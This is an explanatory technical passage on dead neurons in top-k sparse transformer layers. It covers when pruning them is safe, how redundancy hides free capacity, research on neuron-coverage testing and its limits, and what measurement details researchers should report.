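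### Pruning and unfamiliar inputs

Deleting a dead neuron leaves the layer's output unchanged on every possible input only if no input can activate the neuron or its output weights are all zero. Deleting any other dead neuron is safe on the data tested, and perhaps on similar data.

The four-neuron layer with k = 1 shows the difference. Suppose it outputs two scores, one for the answer "yes" and one for "no". Neurons A and C each have the value (1, 0), which favours "yes", and B has the value (0, 1), which favours "no". C and D never fire on the three test inputs, so an engineer deletes both.

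| Input | Output of the full layer | Output after deleting C and D |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 1), test data | (8, 0) | (8, 0) |
| (1, 2), test data | (0, 8) | (0, 8) |
| (3, 2), test data | (12, 0) | (12, 0) |
| (−1, −1), unfamiliar | (3, 0) | (0, 0) |
| (−3, 1), unfamiliar | (5, 0) | (0, 4) |

The two layers agree exactly on the test data. On (−3, 1), the full layer favours "yes" and the pruned layer favours "no", because B fires instead of the deleted C. All the differences come from deleting C. Deleting D changes nothing because D can't fire at k = 1, although that might not hold if someone later raised k or trained the model further.

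The table doesn't show which layer's output for (−3, 1) is correct. If C's weights are random, the pruned layer's output may well be better there. The difference is a problem either way for an engineer who wants the pruned model to behave exactly like the original, but it may not be for one who only wants good predictions on ordinary text.

Researchers sometimes make much larger deletions deliberately. In their weight-sparse models of Python code, Gao and colleagues isolated the parts needed for one task at a time by freezing everything else at its average activation. Twelve nodes (neurons or the channels they read from and write to) were enough to choose the right closing quotation mark almost perfectly. This doesn't show that the rest of the model was unused, because the task covers a tiny part of Python. The same caution applies to a neuron that is silent on a validation set, although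 the set is usually much broader than a single task.

The data used to choose the neurons can't also show that deleting them is safe, even for text of the same kind. Suppose a layer has 10,000 neurons that each fire about once per million tokens. In a test of a million tokens, about 3,700 of them will be silent by chance. If an engineer deletes those neurons, the pruned model will lose about 3,700 firings over the next million tokens, even though its outputs on the first million were identical to the original model's. Each lost firing can also affect predictions for later tokens, because attention carries information forward.

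A better procedure is to choose the neurons on one sample and compare the full and pruned models on another. If none of the deleted neurons fires in the second sample, the rule of three gives an upper bound on how often at least one of them would fire on similar text. To learn about other kinds of text, the engineer has to run both models on them.

### Dead share and free capacity

The share of dead neurons can understate how much more a layer could learn, because live neurons can be redundant too. Suppose one layer has 1,000 live neurons that form 500 identical pairs, and another has 500 distinct live neurons and 500 dead ones. Both layers have only 500 distinct live neurons, but the dead share is zero in the first and 50 per cent in the second.

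Without a top-k rule, one neuron with twice the value could replace each pair of identical neurons. Under a top-k rule, the pair takes up two of the k places whenever it fires. Merging the two neurons frees a place for the next neuron in the ranking, which may change the output. Duplicates waste active places as well as width, and a count of dead neurons doesn't measure either kind of waste.

When Gao and colleagues analysed how one of their models closes nested lists, they removed a few apparently duplicate nodes and rescaled others to compensate. They warn that this can hide superposition, in which several features share the same units, but thought the redundancy here was probably harmless. The removed nodes were part of a working circuit, so a count of dead units would not have included them.

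A live neuron can also carry several features. In the 1,024-neuron layer that Korznikov and colleagues trained to imitate a wider layer of the Sparse Transformer, one neuron combined four unrelated functions of the original neurons: body parts after "own", verbs after "they", the words "again" and "in" after "together", and expressions of time after "upon". Each original neuron's function was spread mostly over about 20 neurons in the smaller layer.

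Even a layer without dead neurons may be able to represent more features by sharing its neurons among them, with some loss of accuracy and interpretability. Measuring free capacity therefore requires comparing trained models, as described earlier, rather than counting dead neurons.

### Testing until every neuron has fired

If dead neurons might hide behaviour that nobody has tested, one response is to keep adding tests until none are left. Software engineers use a similar idea called code coverage, the share of a program's code that a set of tests runs. *DeepXplore* (2017) adapted it to neural networks as neuron coverage, the share of neurons whose activation exceeds a chosen threshold on at least one test input. If the threshold is zero and a dead neuron is one that never fires, then

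neuron coverage = 1 − dead share

For a top-k model, the closest counterpart is a later variant called top-k neuron coverage. It counts the neurons that rank among the k most active in their layer on at least one input.

*DeepXplore* reported that all 10,000 handwritten digits in the MNIST test set together covered only 57.7, 76.4 and 83.6 per cent of the neurons in three networks. It presented neuron coverage as a much better measure than code coverage of how thoroughly such networks had been tested. *DeepHunter* (2018) then showed that a search guided by coverage can raise coverage considerably. In one network, the share of neurons pushed beyond their normal range rose from 0.7 to 10.3 per cent.

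Several papers have questioned whether higher coverage finds more faults. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) pointed to experiments in which 25 random inputs covered nearly all of a network's neurons, and reported that unusual behaviour could still turn up after coverage had reached 100 per cent. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reported the finding stated in its title. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) compared seven coverage measures with the number of faults across 210 combinations of model, dataset, measure and test size, and its results also cast doubt on the link between coverage and faults.

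One reply from defenders of coverage was that it finds different faults. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) repeated an earlier critical study and also found that tests guided by coverage were less effective than tests guided by gradients. But retraining a network on the gradient-based tests did not repair the defects that the coverage-based tests had found.

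The other reply was to design better measures. In 2023, other researchers proposed Neural Coverage (NLC), which uses the variation and correlation of neurons' outputs instead of counting neurons above a threshold. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, object that NLC can fall when someone adds tests. If two tests give a neuron activations of +10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two tests with activations of +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, although the tests now cover more cases. NLC's designers avoided this by ignoring tests that lower the score, but the result then depends on the order of the tests. In one network, shuffling the same images changed the score by up to 10.42 per cent. A plain count of neurons that have fired never falls when tests are added, and it doesn't depend on their order.

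Kim and colleagues also argue that a test set's coverage is different from its ability to reveal faults, since a set made up entirely of edge cases may reveal many faults but cover few neurons. They add that most studies have counted only adversarial examples, inputs altered on purpose to cause errors, as faults. Those studies therefore provide less evidence about ordinary mistakes.

The most relevant evidence for language models is *Antidote or Placebo?* (2026), in which Ren, Song and colleagues tested seven coverage measures on transformers. They began with 5,000 texts that a model classified correctly, then added altered versions. Some alterations, such as a misspelt word, left the model's answer unchanged, while similar ones made it wrong. If coverage detects errors, the alterations that caused them should raise it more than the harmless ones. Across all the measures and types of model,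 the difference was only about 0.3 percentage points. Some of the differences were statistically significant, so the effect may be real, but it is too small to be of much practical use.

Coverage did better as a measure of variety. It reflected how widely the texts were spread in 26 of 33 configurations, and how evenly they represented the different classes in 30. Using coverage to guide the search for new tests also produced 4.56 per cent more errors according to the paper's abstract, or 3.35 per cent more according to its introduction. Ren and colleagues recommend coverage as a supplement to other tests, and the evidence supports little more than that.

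One measure used by Ren and colleagues counts neurons whose activation exceeds the highest value recorded on the training data. A dead neuron that never fired on those data has a recorded maximum of zero, so its first firing would count. In decoder-only models, the type that includes most current chatbots, harmless alterations raised this measure by 21.8 percentage points and alterations that caused errors raised it by 22.6. **The first firing of a dead neuron is therefore probably a sign of unfamiliar input, and only very weak evidence of an error.** The comparison is indirect, because Ren and colleagues averaged each neuron's activations over all the tokens in a text and did not test a top-k model. They also left out top-k neuron coverage because it takes more computation.

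Even if every neuron in a top-k model fired during testing, that would prove little. In a layer with 8,192 neurons and k = 8, every neuron could in principle fire within 1,024 tokens, but there are about 5 × 10²⁶ possible sets of eight active neurons. Most of these sets may never occur, but behaviour that depends on a particular set could easily remain untested.

Full coverage may also be impossible. Kim and colleagues note that even ordinary software tests rarely reach 100 per cent coverage, partly because some of the goals are impossible to meet. Making an unreachable neuron fire is one such goal. Even when a test makes a dead neuron fire, the firing may be incidental.

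Dead neurons can still help testers find gaps in their data. For example, if a group of neurons never fires on the validation set but fires regularly on legal contracts, the validation set lacks something that contracts contain. The testers should then examine the model's answers on contracts, whether or not those neurons matter.

### What to report about dead neurons

The share of dead neurons is hard to interpret without knowing how researchers measured it. The last column below shows what Korznikov and colleagues published for the Sparse Transformer.

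| Detail | Why readers need it | Sparse Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset | A neuron may respond to something the data lack | TinyStories validation stories |
| Number of tokens | It limits how often a silent neuron could fire on similar text | Not stated, about 2.5 million by estimate |
| Threshold | A stricter or looser threshold can change the share greatly | Less than one firing per million tokens |
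| Layer | Dead neurons may be concentrated in a few layers | One share for each model |
| Resets | A recently reset neuron has had little time to learn | Every 1,000 steps, below five firings per million tokens |
| Firing on other named corpora | It shows whether the neurons are silent only on the original data | None reported |

The choice of threshold can greatly change how many neurons count as covered. In Ren and colleagues' results for Llama-2, the same texts covered 96.6 per cent of neurons at a threshold of 0.25 but only 37.1 per cent at 0.75.

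Kim and colleagues recommend reporting coverage separately for each layer, because a total can hide large differences. In the networks they tested, the last layer contributed over 89 per cent of the NLC score. The number of documents is also worth stating, because tokens from the same document are not independent.

Tools for this kind of reporting already exist for image networks. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (Usman, Sun and colleagues, 2022) describes DNNCov, which measures several kinds of coverage and produces a report. For a top-k language model, researchers could publish how many times each neuron fired on each corpus, which would be 40,960 numbers per corpus for the main Sparse Transformer. Readers could then apply their own threshold.
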